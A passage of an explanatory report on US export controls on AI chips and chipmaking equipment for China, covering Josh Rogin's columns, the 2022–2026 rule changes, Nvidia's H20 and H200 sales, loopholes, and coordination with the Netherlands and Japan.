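# Josh Rogin on chip export controls and the US-China AI race

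## Who is Josh Rogin, and what do the chip controls restrict?

Josh Rogin is an American journalist who writes about foreign policy and national security, particularly Asia and the rivalry between the United States and China. As part of that rivalry, the US government began in October 2022 to require a licence for selling China the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make advanced chips. It has rewritten the rules several times since. American companies want those sales and American security officials worry about them, so the controls involve both business and national security. *Josh Rogin*, a short biography from the Global Taiwan Institute, describes the growing overlap of the two as a theme of his columns and his book.

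Rogin's first reporting job was with the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, which sent him to the Pentagon. He later wrote for Congressional Quarterly, Foreign Policy, The Daily Beast and Bloomberg View, among others, and became an opinion columnist at The Washington Post in 2016. In March 2021 he brought out *Chaos Under Heaven*, a book about the infighting over China policy in Donald Trump's first administration. According to the Publishers Weekly review, it argues that the instinct to confront China was right. Some profiles still introduce Rogin only as a columnist, but the McCain Institute's *Josh Rogin* and the Global Taiwan Institute list him as Lead Global Security Analyst at Washington Post Intelligence, the newspaper's data and analysis venture. The venture has other technology writers, including Benjamin Guggenheim, whom it hired in February 2026 to write a newsletter on AI and tech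 policy (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post Intelligence hires Guggenheim to write AI/tech policy newsletter*), so its work on AI is not necessarily Rogin's.

Rogin mixes opinion with reporting, and the reporting relies on people in government. The publisher's description of *Chaos Under Heaven*, from Open Road Media, promotes his access to top US officials in the White House and deep in the foreign policy bureaucracy. The book's reviewer in the New York Journal of Books likewise found that he knows many of the people involved and looks into their personal and institutional interests. Documents matter to him too. In *China's aggression and the Trump administration's shortsightedness*, the China scholar Jude Blanchette recounts that Rogin dates his "awakening" on China to 2003, when as a paralegal he came across State Department papers on Beijing's support for the Sudanese government during the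 genocide in Darfur.

Reporting based on sources like these can be very good evidence of what officials believed, what they proposed and who opposed them, but it is weaker evidence of whether the officials were right. Someone in the Pentagon who wants a chip kept out of China has a position to defend, and even a sincere briefing from that person doesn't establish how much the chip would help the Chinese armed forces.

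### Chips and licences

An export control is a government rule that forbids selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. It keeps a list of controlled products and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may sell controlled American goods to without a licence. An applicant's chances of getting a licence depend heavily on which review policy BIS applies. BIS weighs each application on its facts under "case-by-case review", but a "presumption of denial" means it will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

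Logic chips perform calculations, and memory chips store data. AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, H20 and H200, are logic chips built to train and run AI models. That work consists mostly of enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions, many of them done at the same time. The two common kinds of memory chip are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off.

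Factories build all of these on discs of silicon. They print circuit patterns with light, a step called lithography. They also add and etch away very thin layers of material. The industry labels each generation of this process in nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors in the same space and less energy per calculation, though it no longer measures any one part of the chip. American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the equipment, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

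### The October 2022 controls

The main rule is BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, announced on 7 October 2022. It took effect in stages over two weeks, starting with the limits on chipmaking equipment. The limits on work by Americans followed on 12 October, and those on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

BIS required a licence for AI chips that reached both of two limits, one on computing power and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together, and a fast chip with slow connections is much less useful for that. The requirement also covered computers and circuit boards containing such chips, along with the associated software and technology. Applications to sell to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS expected this part of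 the rule to add about 1,600 applications a year, out of 1,700 for the whole rule.

The supercomputer control depends on how the buyer will use the goods. Many ordinary chips and computers below the AI chip limits still need a licence if the seller knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and the space is about the size of a cube 10.5 metres on each side. The control also covers installing, maintaining and repairing a supercomputer, so a Chinese centre that already owned one could not freely buy American spare parts for it.

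Blocking finished chips would achieve little for long if Chinese factories could buy the tools to make their own. BIS therefore required a licence for goods bound for any plant in China that makes chips at or beyond these thresholds:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors (which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it), or from a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or less;
- DRAM with a half-pitch, meaning half the distance between repeated features, of 18 nanometres or less;
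- NAND flash memory with 128 or more layers of storage cells.

The announcement, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), combines the two tests for logic chips into one, but under the regulation, meeting either test is enough.

A seller needs a licence to supply any item within BIS's jurisdiction, including ordinary parts and chemicals, if it knows the item is going to a plant over the thresholds. If the seller does not know how advanced the plant is, it still needs a licence for production equipment, materials, software and technical know-how. Certain machines for depositing thin films need a licence for any Chinese plant. BIS also covered components for China's own makers of chipmaking equipment, which would otherwise have been an obvious way around the controls. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licences for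 Chinese-owned plants, but promised case-by-case review for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries.

The last main restriction applies to "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They need a licence to ship, arrange the shipment of, or service goods that help a Chinese plant over the thresholds develop or make chips, even if the goods are otherwise outside American jurisdiction. For example, an American engineer needs a licence to maintain a foreign-made machine in such a plant.

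Earlier limits generally applied only when the American knew that the work contributed to a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. BIS argued that this test had stopped working because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces, which makes it hard to tell what a chip is for. The new test depends on what kind of chips the plant makes, which an engineer can usually find out even if the final customer can't be known.

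### How the rules reach goods made abroad

Factories outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan, make most advanced chips, so a control only on shipments from American ports would miss most of the trade. BIS covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a European designer, who sells it to a cloud company in Beijing. Although no American firm is a party to the sale, it needs a licence from Washington under the October 2022 rule for advanced chips if the chip exceeds the rule's limits, the seller knows it is going to China, and it is made with certain American technology. The chip meets this last condition if it is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component, such as an essential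 machine, is itself a product of that technology. Knowledge legally includes being aware that something is highly probable, so sellers can't avoid the rule by ignoring signs that a chip is going to China. Because advanced plants nearly everywhere use some American tools or design software, the rule covers nearly all chips of this class.

BIS wrote a second version for supercomputers, which covers a wider range of goods but only for that use. It also extended an existing Entity List version to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. These include seven national supercomputing centres, the chip designer Phytium, the National University of Defense Technology and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, and that conventional controls would not stop them.

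The rule also covers AI chip designs that Chinese companies send to foreign factories for production. Sending a design out of China requires an American licence if it comes from a company headquartered in China, was produced with certain American software, and will be used to make a chip over the limits. BIS cited past cases in which Chinese-designed chips had ended up supporting the country's military modernisation.

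The controls rely on knowing where goods finally go. Diversion occurs when controlled chips reach a forbidden user through a third party or country. On the same day as the main rule, BIS announced a policy for when a foreign government holds up American inspections of a buyer. After 60 days without a check, BIS would put the buyer on a list of unverified companies, and after another 60 days it would begin moving the buyer to the Entity List.

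### The stated military reason

BIS justified the controls mainly by citing the Chinese military's use of computing power. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. It also pointed to the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, for which simulation can replace some physical tests. Another reason was the use of AI to monitor Chinese citizens.

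BIS gave more specific evidence for its claims about supercomputers than for its claims about military AI. It said the National University of Defense Technology had used American processors in its TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers, which the US government had said in 2015 were believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities. The published explanation lists military uses of AI but names no comparable system. Officials may have had classified evidence for that part of the case, but readers cannot verify it from the rule.

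BIS also said it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for uses contrary to American interests, not just keep particular chips from particular army units. It noted Beijing's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Because it considered civilian and military research in China hard to separate, it controlled sales to the whole country. A Chinese internet company with no known military customer needs a licence for the same chip as a weapons laboratory does.

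### Changes since 2022

The rules have since moved in both directions.

- October 2023: BIS tightened both halves of the policy, with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) for chips and supercomputers and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) for chipmaking equipment. The chip rule took effect on 17 November.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, and further kinds of chipmaking equipment.
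- January to August 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, and in the summer reopened sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that it had blocked in April.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* sets out. Among the conditions in the text from BIS are an independent laboratory test of every shipment and screening against unauthorised remote users.
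- May 2026: BIS confirmed that the licence requirement dating from November 2023 also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left this in doubt.
- November 2026: A new rule, in force since 19 November, requires licences for chips bound for data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

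## What does Rogin argue about China's military AI and US leadership?

Rogin's most consistent complaint about American policy on Chinese technology is that presidents and their economic advisers ease the pressure in return for talks or a trade deal. He made this complaint about the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and about Joe Biden's China policy in 2023. In the 2023 column he criticises the handling of the October 2022 controls, but he doesn't mention AI or the Chinese armed forces.

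### ZTE, the book and Biden

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years, after finding that the company had lied about punishing staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE couldn't build its phones and network equipment without American chips, and within weeks it halted most of its business. In May Trump announced that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping were working to get the company running again.

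Rogin's Washington Post column that month was *China gave Trump a list of crazy demands*, and the rest of the headline said Trump had "caved" to one. Editors often write headlines, so "crazy" and "caved" may not be Rogin's words. According to The Strategist's *The art of the backflip*, the fifth demand concerned the "appropriate" handling of the ZTE case. The list is evidence that China sought relief from an export penalty as part of a trade negotiation. Trump called the Post's coverage false, but he confirmed the connection in the same message when he wrote that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal".

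Something similar happened with Huawei, China's largest telecoms company and now its main designer of AI chips. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. A month later, after meeting Xi in Osaka, Trump said American companies could keep selling some products to the company.

*Chaos Under Heaven* covers these years. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Rogin blames the Trump administration's disjointed China policy on divisions between the trade adviser Peter Navarro, the Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin, the chief of staff John Kelly and others. He also contrasts Trump's public hostility to China with his efforts to befriend its leader. The Washington Examiner's review, *China's predictable chaos*, lists mixed messages on Taiwan among the administration's failings. The book came out nineteen months before the October 2022 controls, so it can't show what Rogin thought of them.

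He found similar divisions under Biden. In his column of 26 April 2023, *Biden's economic diplomacy push with China is high risk, low reward*, he reported that Biden's top national security officials had met on 6 April and that several had argued for economic engagement with Beijing. Two senior Commerce officials then went to China, partly to explore a visit by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen wanted to go too. Government spokespeople told Rogin that the strategy had not changed, but several unnamed officials told him of growing tension over it.

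Rogin recommends that neither Yellen nor Raimondo go to Beijing until Secretary of State Antony Blinken has rescheduled the trip he called off that February over the Chinese spy balloon. He argues that Beijing habitually draws American administrations into economic dialogues that only delay action against unfair trade. He still wants engagement alongside competition and grants that more economic pressure would carry risks. He also credits Raimondo with a relatively tough stance, citing her support for legislation to revive American chip manufacturing.

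Rogin gives the chip controls one sentence, as an example of the weaknesses that national security officials saw in Biden's strategy. He writes that the administration had announced technology restrictions six months earlier and still hadn't released the final rules. This is accurate, but all of the October 2022 rule was already in force. It was an "interim final" rule, which can bind companies while the agency is still collecting comments. Only the tighter revision of October 2023 was still to come. The delay kept the weaknesses of the first version in place for longer, but it didn't leave China free to buy the best Nvidia chips.

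Rogin's view doesn't noticeably change between 2018 and 2023. He objects to letting Beijing set the terms for better relations, first when Trump does it and then when Biden's economic officials do.

### Would the chips strengthen China's armed forces?

The military case for the controls has three steps: chips sold to civilian companies benefit the armed forces, more computing power improves military AI, and withholding the chips slows the armed forces down. Rogin states none of these in his April 2023 column. He comes closest in the last sentence, where he writes that the United States can expect neither fair competition nor security until it addresses China's economic aggression. This links trade to security but doesn't explain how chips affect either. Officials and other analysts make the fuller argument.

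The best evidence on whether the Chinese military wants American chips comes from its own public procurement documents. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a study of thousands of these documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The PLA was trying to buy AI for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and to make its systems more autonomous. It was also looking for chips, often American designs.

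Documents like these are more convincing than a general statement by an American official, because Chinese military buyers wrote them to get what they needed from suppliers. But the notices are only requests, so they can't show how many chips arrived or how well the resulting systems worked, and public records leave out secret purchases. The notices are consistent with BIS's older evidence that the National University of Defense Technology had built supercomputers with American processors.

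The PLA can also benefit from imported chips without having the chips itself. If a Chinese internet company uses them to train a capable model, the PLA can use the model or hire the company to adapt it. Some of China's strongest models are free for anyone to download. Military-civil fusion makes this kind of transfer a policy, but it would be possible without one. A promise that no chip will go to a military customer therefore gives limited protection, and BIS had some grounds for controlling sales to the whole country. But the controls also restrict a great deal of ordinary commercial work, and there is no public estimate of what share of that work helps the military.

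Computing power improves some military uses of AI more than others. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) calls chips the foundation of all modern weaponry, including missiles, drones and fighter jets, and argues that America needs better technology because it probably can't out-manufacture China. Chips in general are that important, but this is a weak argument for blocking an H200, because a missile or a small drone carries processors far below the AI chip limits, and China can make many of those itself. Data-centre chips are more useful for training large models, running simulations and combining reports from many sensors. The procurement records suggest the PLA wants this sort of work done, so the military argument is strongest for these uses.

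American officials have made the claim in broader terms. Chalfant (2026) reported in *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons* that Joshua Rudd, Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told Congress in writing that China was "aggressively" seeking AI chips to speed up its development of AI-enhanced weapons. Rudd was answering questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was scrutinising Trump's export policy. His answer is notable because it was so awkward for the president who had nominated him, but it is still an assertion about China's intentions and doesn't show how much better the weapons would be.

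The claim that withholding chips slows the PLA has the least direct support. Armed forces need only a fraction of a country's computing power, and Beijing can give the PLA priority for whatever chips China makes, buys or smuggles. James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement (an agreement among several dozen countries on controlling exports of arms and sensitive technology), raises a related doubt in *The End of Export Controls*. He argues that China is doing well in missiles and weapons of mass destruction without American help, despite controls on the relevant technology.

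Missiles are an imperfect comparison, though. A designer can improve a missile with a modest amount of computing, whereas the most capable AI models take thousands of chips running for weeks or months. A chip shortage therefore limits the number and quality of models that all Chinese developers can train, which leaves the PLA with fewer good ones to adopt. This indirect effect is a better reason for the controls than the hope of keeping every chip away from the military. It also means that the controls' military value depends on how far they hold back China's AI industry as a whole, which is also what the debate over US leadership is about.

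### What the United States sold, and what China refused

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described the October 2022 controls at the time as a transformation of American technology competition with China. The month before, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

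Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the two policies that follow from this disagreement "freeze in place" and "sliding scale". Under "freeze in place", Washington sets a fixed performance limit, so the gap between the chips Americans and Chinese can buy grows with every new American generation. Under "sliding scale", the limit rises as Huawei and its Chinese competitors improve, so Nvidia can keep offering China chips slightly better than local ones. The H20 and H200 decisions moved policy towards the sliding scale.

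Nvidia designed the H20 to fall within the American limits. The Trump administration blocked it anyway in April 2025, then relented after Trump met Jensen Huang at the White House. Huang was then Nvidia's chief executive but has since resigned (Dent, 2026, *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*). Nvidia announced on 15 July that it would resume sales, according to FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Under an unusual condition added in August, Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips concerned. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) saw the licences as part of the trade truce with Beijing.

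On 8 December, weeks after meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to vetted Chinese customers and that the Treasury would get 25%, as Sinica Podcast's interview with Paul Triolo recounts. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* noted that federal prosecutors in Texas had announced the same day that they had intercepted smuggled H200s.

In January 2026 BIS turned the announcement into a licensing policy. The policy required the laboratory tests and the screening of remote users, and it limited the total computing power a company could ship to China to half of what it shipped to American customers. The administration collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips, most of them made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

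| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to allow sales | July 2025, after a ban in April | December 2025, with licence terms in January 2026 |
| US government's share | 15% of revenue | 25%, as a tariff |
| Calculations per second (16-bit) | about 148 trillion | about 990 trillion |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes |
| Data rate between memory and processor | 4.0 terabytes per second | 4.8 terabytes per second |

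The performance figures are Nvidia's own, for the original version of the H20. The second decision was much bigger because the H200 is a strong chip for developing AI. It does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the H20, which matters most for training models. Its memory is only a fifth faster, and memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model answers questions, so the H20 was already useful for running AI.

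Beijing didn't let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H20 or H200 chips freely. It opened a security investigation into the H20, which led to a de facto import ban, and it continued to block the H200 after Washington approved it. That was still the position in May 2026, when the South China Morning Post published *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice*. Consistent with this, Nvidia reported negligible H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025.

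### Does selling chips keep America ahead?

A search found no column, report or interview in which Rogin discusses the H20 or H200. In 2018 and 2023 he objected to making concessions for the sake of trade talks, and he might well object to sales of these chips for the same reason, but that is an inference.

Huang was the best-known advocate of selling Nvidia's chips to China. Developers write AI software with Nvidia's programming tools, and rewriting it for another company's chips is slow and expensive. While Chinese developers use those tools, Nvidia gets the income and Huawei has fewer customers to help it find and fix faults in its chips. If they are cut off from Nvidia, they have to make Huawei's chips work. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put the aim more crudely in July 2025 when he spoke of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. As Rhodium Group explains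 it, the administration argued that a fixed limit would let Huawei take over the large Chinese market as soon as it could match the best chip Nvidia was allowed to sell.

Lewis would loosen controls on chips further than the administration but keep those on the machines and methods used to make them. He regards chips as commodities and thinks that restricting their export does more harm than good in the technology contest. His distinction has some merit, because a chip wears out and becomes obsolete, while a machine or manufacturing method lets China produce chips for years. But an AI chip is also a means of production, because companies use it to make models, and a model trained on an H200 remains useful after the chip is obsolete.

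Defenders of the controls mostly deny that China will let itself become dependent on American chips. According to CNAS (2025), the idea that China will stay "hooked" on them contradicts everything known about Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Beijing can use American chips to cover its current shortage while it builds up its own industry. CNAS points out that the H200 would fill the most serious gap in Chinese AI, which is high-end computing power for training that China can't yet produce in quantity. Even after the American concession, Chinese authorities were reportedly considering another $70 billion in incentives for domestic chipmakers.

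The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) agrees that the sale was a poor bargain but expects it to have little fundamental effect on China's computing power. The two assessments differ mainly on the number of chips involved. A few thousand H200s would change little, while several hundred thousand would let Chinese companies train much larger models. Beijing's refusal has so far kept the number down, so the sale has had little chance to produce either the hoped-for dependence or the feared boost to Chinese AI.

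That refusal is still hard to reconcile with the case for selling chips to China, which depends on China wanting to buy them. The South China Morning Post reported that in April 2026 DeepSeek, the maker of China's best-known AI models, announced a move to Huawei's chips, six days after Huang warned that this would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States. Huang's supporters can answer, with some justification, that the controls drove DeepSeek to Huawei. Ruwitch (2025), in *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip industry*, described Chinese chipmakers hurrying to escape Western control over their supplies, and the threat of another sudden ban gives any customer good reason to look elsewhere. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls and four before the ban on ZTE. The controls probably sped up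 a policy that Beijing would have followed anyway, and reopening sales in 2025 didn't reverse it.

The research-funding argument is easier to check. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion of its roughly $130 billion revenue in China, including Hong Kong, and spent about $13 billion on research and development. Losing that much revenue would cripple many companies, but Nvidia had more demand elsewhere than it could easily meet. In the quarter to October 2025, with almost no H20 sales, its revenue was 62% higher than a year before. The argument may be stronger for smaller firms and for equipment makers that depend more on Chinese customers. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) calls for a clear, consistent and bipartisan strategy. Companies planning factories and research years ahead would presumably value that as much as any single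 licence.

The revenue share weakens the case for selling the chips. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that a 15% levy does not reduce any security risk and may make American companies less profitable and so less competitive. If the H20 poses no such risk, there is no security reason to restrict it. Sullivan made a similar objection to bargaining over the controls, saying in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that restrictions essential to national security "should not be up for negotiation". He helped design the controls and so was defending his own work, but Beijing does have more reason to press for concessions once it has seen Washington make one.

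By November 2026, opinion in Washington had turned against the companies selling chips to China. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would hold back China's own chip industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). She wanted exports scrutinized more closely because Chinese companies had obtained leading technology and copied it. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of protecting loopholes for China while claiming to want to win the AI race.

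## Can the controls work, given their loopholes and the need for allies?

In *Biden's economic diplomacy push with China is high risk, low reward* (April 2023), Rogin complains about the wait for final rules. A search found no other remark by him on gaps in the chip controls, and nothing on smuggling, licensing decisions or the controls that American allies have adopted.

Because of the delay, when Rogin was writing, Nvidia was still legally selling Chinese companies a chip that calculated as fast as one the rules were meant to keep from them.

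### How Nvidia got under the 2022 limits

In the October 2022 controls, BIS measured a chip's computing power by multiplying the trillions of calculations it performs per second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, which puts it slightly over the limit at 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit on data rate. Nvidia therefore needed a licence to sell the A100 to China.

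A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by getting under one of them. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 still scored 4,992 for computing, but it needed no licence. Nvidia then slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, and sold that version as the H800. DeepSeek later said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

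Slower links between chips make training take longer, but good engineers can recover much of the lost time by having the chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticizes BIS for relying too much on link speed and underestimating what developers could do with many weaker chips.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate limit, so a chip with a score of 4,800 now needed a licence however slow its links were. BIS also began dividing the score by the chip's area, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by selling several small, dense chips in place of a large one. It set lower limits for less powerful chips, one of them at 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which scores 2,368.

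| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Data rate between chips (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Licence for China under the 2022 limits? | Yes | No | No |
| Licence for China under the 2023 limits? | Yes | Yes | No |

The H20's links are faster than the A100's because Nvidia no longer had a reason to slow them. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* nevertheless credits the 2023 revision with dealing effectively with the main loopholes in chip exports. That seems fair for the most powerful chips, because Nvidia had to halve the computing score to stay under the new limits, a much bigger sacrifice than slowing the links.

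### Chipmaking equipment and Huawei's phone

ChinaTalk was less impressed with the controls on chipmaking, which it thought were failing to slow China as intended. BIS based much of its 2022 equipment rule on what the buyer's plant makes, but many machines can make both ordinary and advanced chips. A machine that a Chinese company buys for an ordinary production line can still help China learn more about making advanced ones.

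American officials had also been fairly generous with licences before 2022. BIS put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020, but it presumed denial only for goods uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. According to BIS figures in Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, the agency approved 113 of 169 applications involving Huawei from November 2020 to April 2021. The Republican congressman Michael McCaul found that licences for Huawei and SMIC came to more than $100 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US-China tech export approval rate proof of policy failure, says ex-Pentagon analyst*. Actual sales may have been much lower, since a licence only sets a ceiling on them.

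The analyst in that headline, Steve Coonen, had resigned from the Pentagon and considered the approvals a serious policy failure. The article traces the problem to the Commerce Department's other job, promoting exports. CSIS's *The Rant Continues* defends BIS's civil servants. It points out that the critics were mostly former Trump officials complaining about data from 2020, when Trump was president, and that Trump had personally ordered relief for ZTE and licences for Huawei. Rogin made the same objection about ZTE in 2018.

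In late August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China at the time, a trip she had been considering when Rogin wrote his column. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the chip led people in US national security circles to ask whether the controls were losing their effect, and Chinese state media said the controls had failed.

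SMIC made the chip without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the Netherlands has never let ASML ship to China. It used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print with longer-wavelength light through a film of water. These machines can't print the finest 7-nanometre patterns in one exposure, so the plant has to split them into parts and expose the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield, the share of finished chips that work.

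War on the Rocks (2023) put China's "breakthrough" in quotation marks and warned that any tighter controls shouldn't endanger American chip companies. Some scepticism about the breakthrough is justified, because the analysis firm TechInsights had found a simple 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in July 2022, three months before the controls began. SMIC evidently had suitable machines by then and spent the following year learning to use them better. The phone is therefore weak evidence that SMIC got machines in breach of the new rules, but good evidence that withholding EUV machines alone wouldn't hold China at 14 nanometres.

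CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that Chinese chipmakers had also been buying equipment as quickly as they could because they expected controls. They then had most of another year to buy from abroad, since Japan's new restrictions began only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. CEPA's *No Carrots, Just Sticks* concludes that the gaps let China stockpile massive amounts of equipment. China's share of ASML's sales was 14% in 2022. It rose to 29% in 2023, or more than €6 billion, according to Defense News' *NATO foreshock runs deep through the Netherlands to China* (2024). Part of the increase came from ASML filling old Chinese orders while other customers postponed theirs.

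### Why the Netherlands and Japan matter

American companies lead in several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but none makes the lithography machines that advanced plants use. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and its one serious rival in DUV immersion is Nikon of Japan. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in depositing and etching thin layers. The CSIS analysis of the three-country deal counts 11 types of equipment in the October 2022 controls for which there was no foreign substitute. Washington restricted those first, partly to move quickly and partly to show its allies that it would bear costs before asking them to.

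Time calls this a major diplomatic gamble. If foreign suppliers had replaced the Americans, US companies would have lost the Chinese market and China might have lost only a few months. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, but Lewis recalls that in the 1980s a Japanese firm still sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines.

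The three governments reached an understanding in early 2023. Just Security describes it as a countrywide ban on selling China the most advanced DUV immersion machines, with licences required for older models. The Dutch government also restricted some equipment for depositing thin layers. Japan's list covered 23 kinds of equipment for lithography, cleaning, deposition and etching. War on the Rocks noted in a 2025 interview that neither country named China as the target.

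Chinese plants could still get many older machines and have the ones they already owned repaired. A lithography machine needs regular maintenance and replacement parts to stay accurate. The American limits on servicing advanced Chinese plants don't bind a Dutch engineer working for a Dutch company, who follows Dutch rules. McGuire (2025), who had worked on the policy in Biden's White House, argued for stronger controls in *Protecting the Foundation* at a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on chipmaking tools and their components in November 2025.

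The allies are understandably reluctant to go further. ASML had already lost the Chinese market for its EUV machines, which cost about €160 million each, when Washington began pressing it over DUV machines as well. CEPA reports that the Dutch resent what they see as American bullying and fear that Washington is going too far in isolating China. Japan agreed to restrictions in 2023 but was resisting further American requests the following spring, according to Defense News.

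The United States and its allies also lack a good forum for agreeing on controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds the existing multilateral arrangements too slow and inflexible for controls like these. The main one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Washington therefore has to persuade each government to act under its own law. Besides the Netherlands and Japan, CSIS lists Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as holders of important chokepoints. South Korean companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies could buy without an American licence until the December 2024 update described in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

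Washington can also compel allies to cooperate. ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources developed in San Diego, so BIS can apply the foreign direct product rule to them. In 2024 the Biden administration threatened to do so, then suggested it would exempt the allies that make the key equipment. CEPA links the threat to a sharp fall in semiconductor shares, including a 7.8% drop at Applied Materials, an American equipment maker. When BIS issued the rule that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

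The retreat was probably sensible. The rule gives Washington a legal claim over a Dutch machine, but American officials can't inspect a Dutch exporter or monitor a service visit to Shanghai without Dutch help. Just Security also finds that enforcement was limited without coordination with allies. A threat can still speed up negotiations if allies believe Washington would carry it out.

### Do the leaks defeat the policy?

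Chinese chipmakers were upgrading older ASML lithography machines to produce 7-nanometre chips, according to a December 2025 Financial Times report cited in CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026). ASML was still selling equipment to Chinese customers and servicing it. CNAS accepts that the resulting chips lag behind the leading edge, but thinks they're good enough to speed up Chinese AI. It also considers controlling the machines more important than controlling any particular chip.

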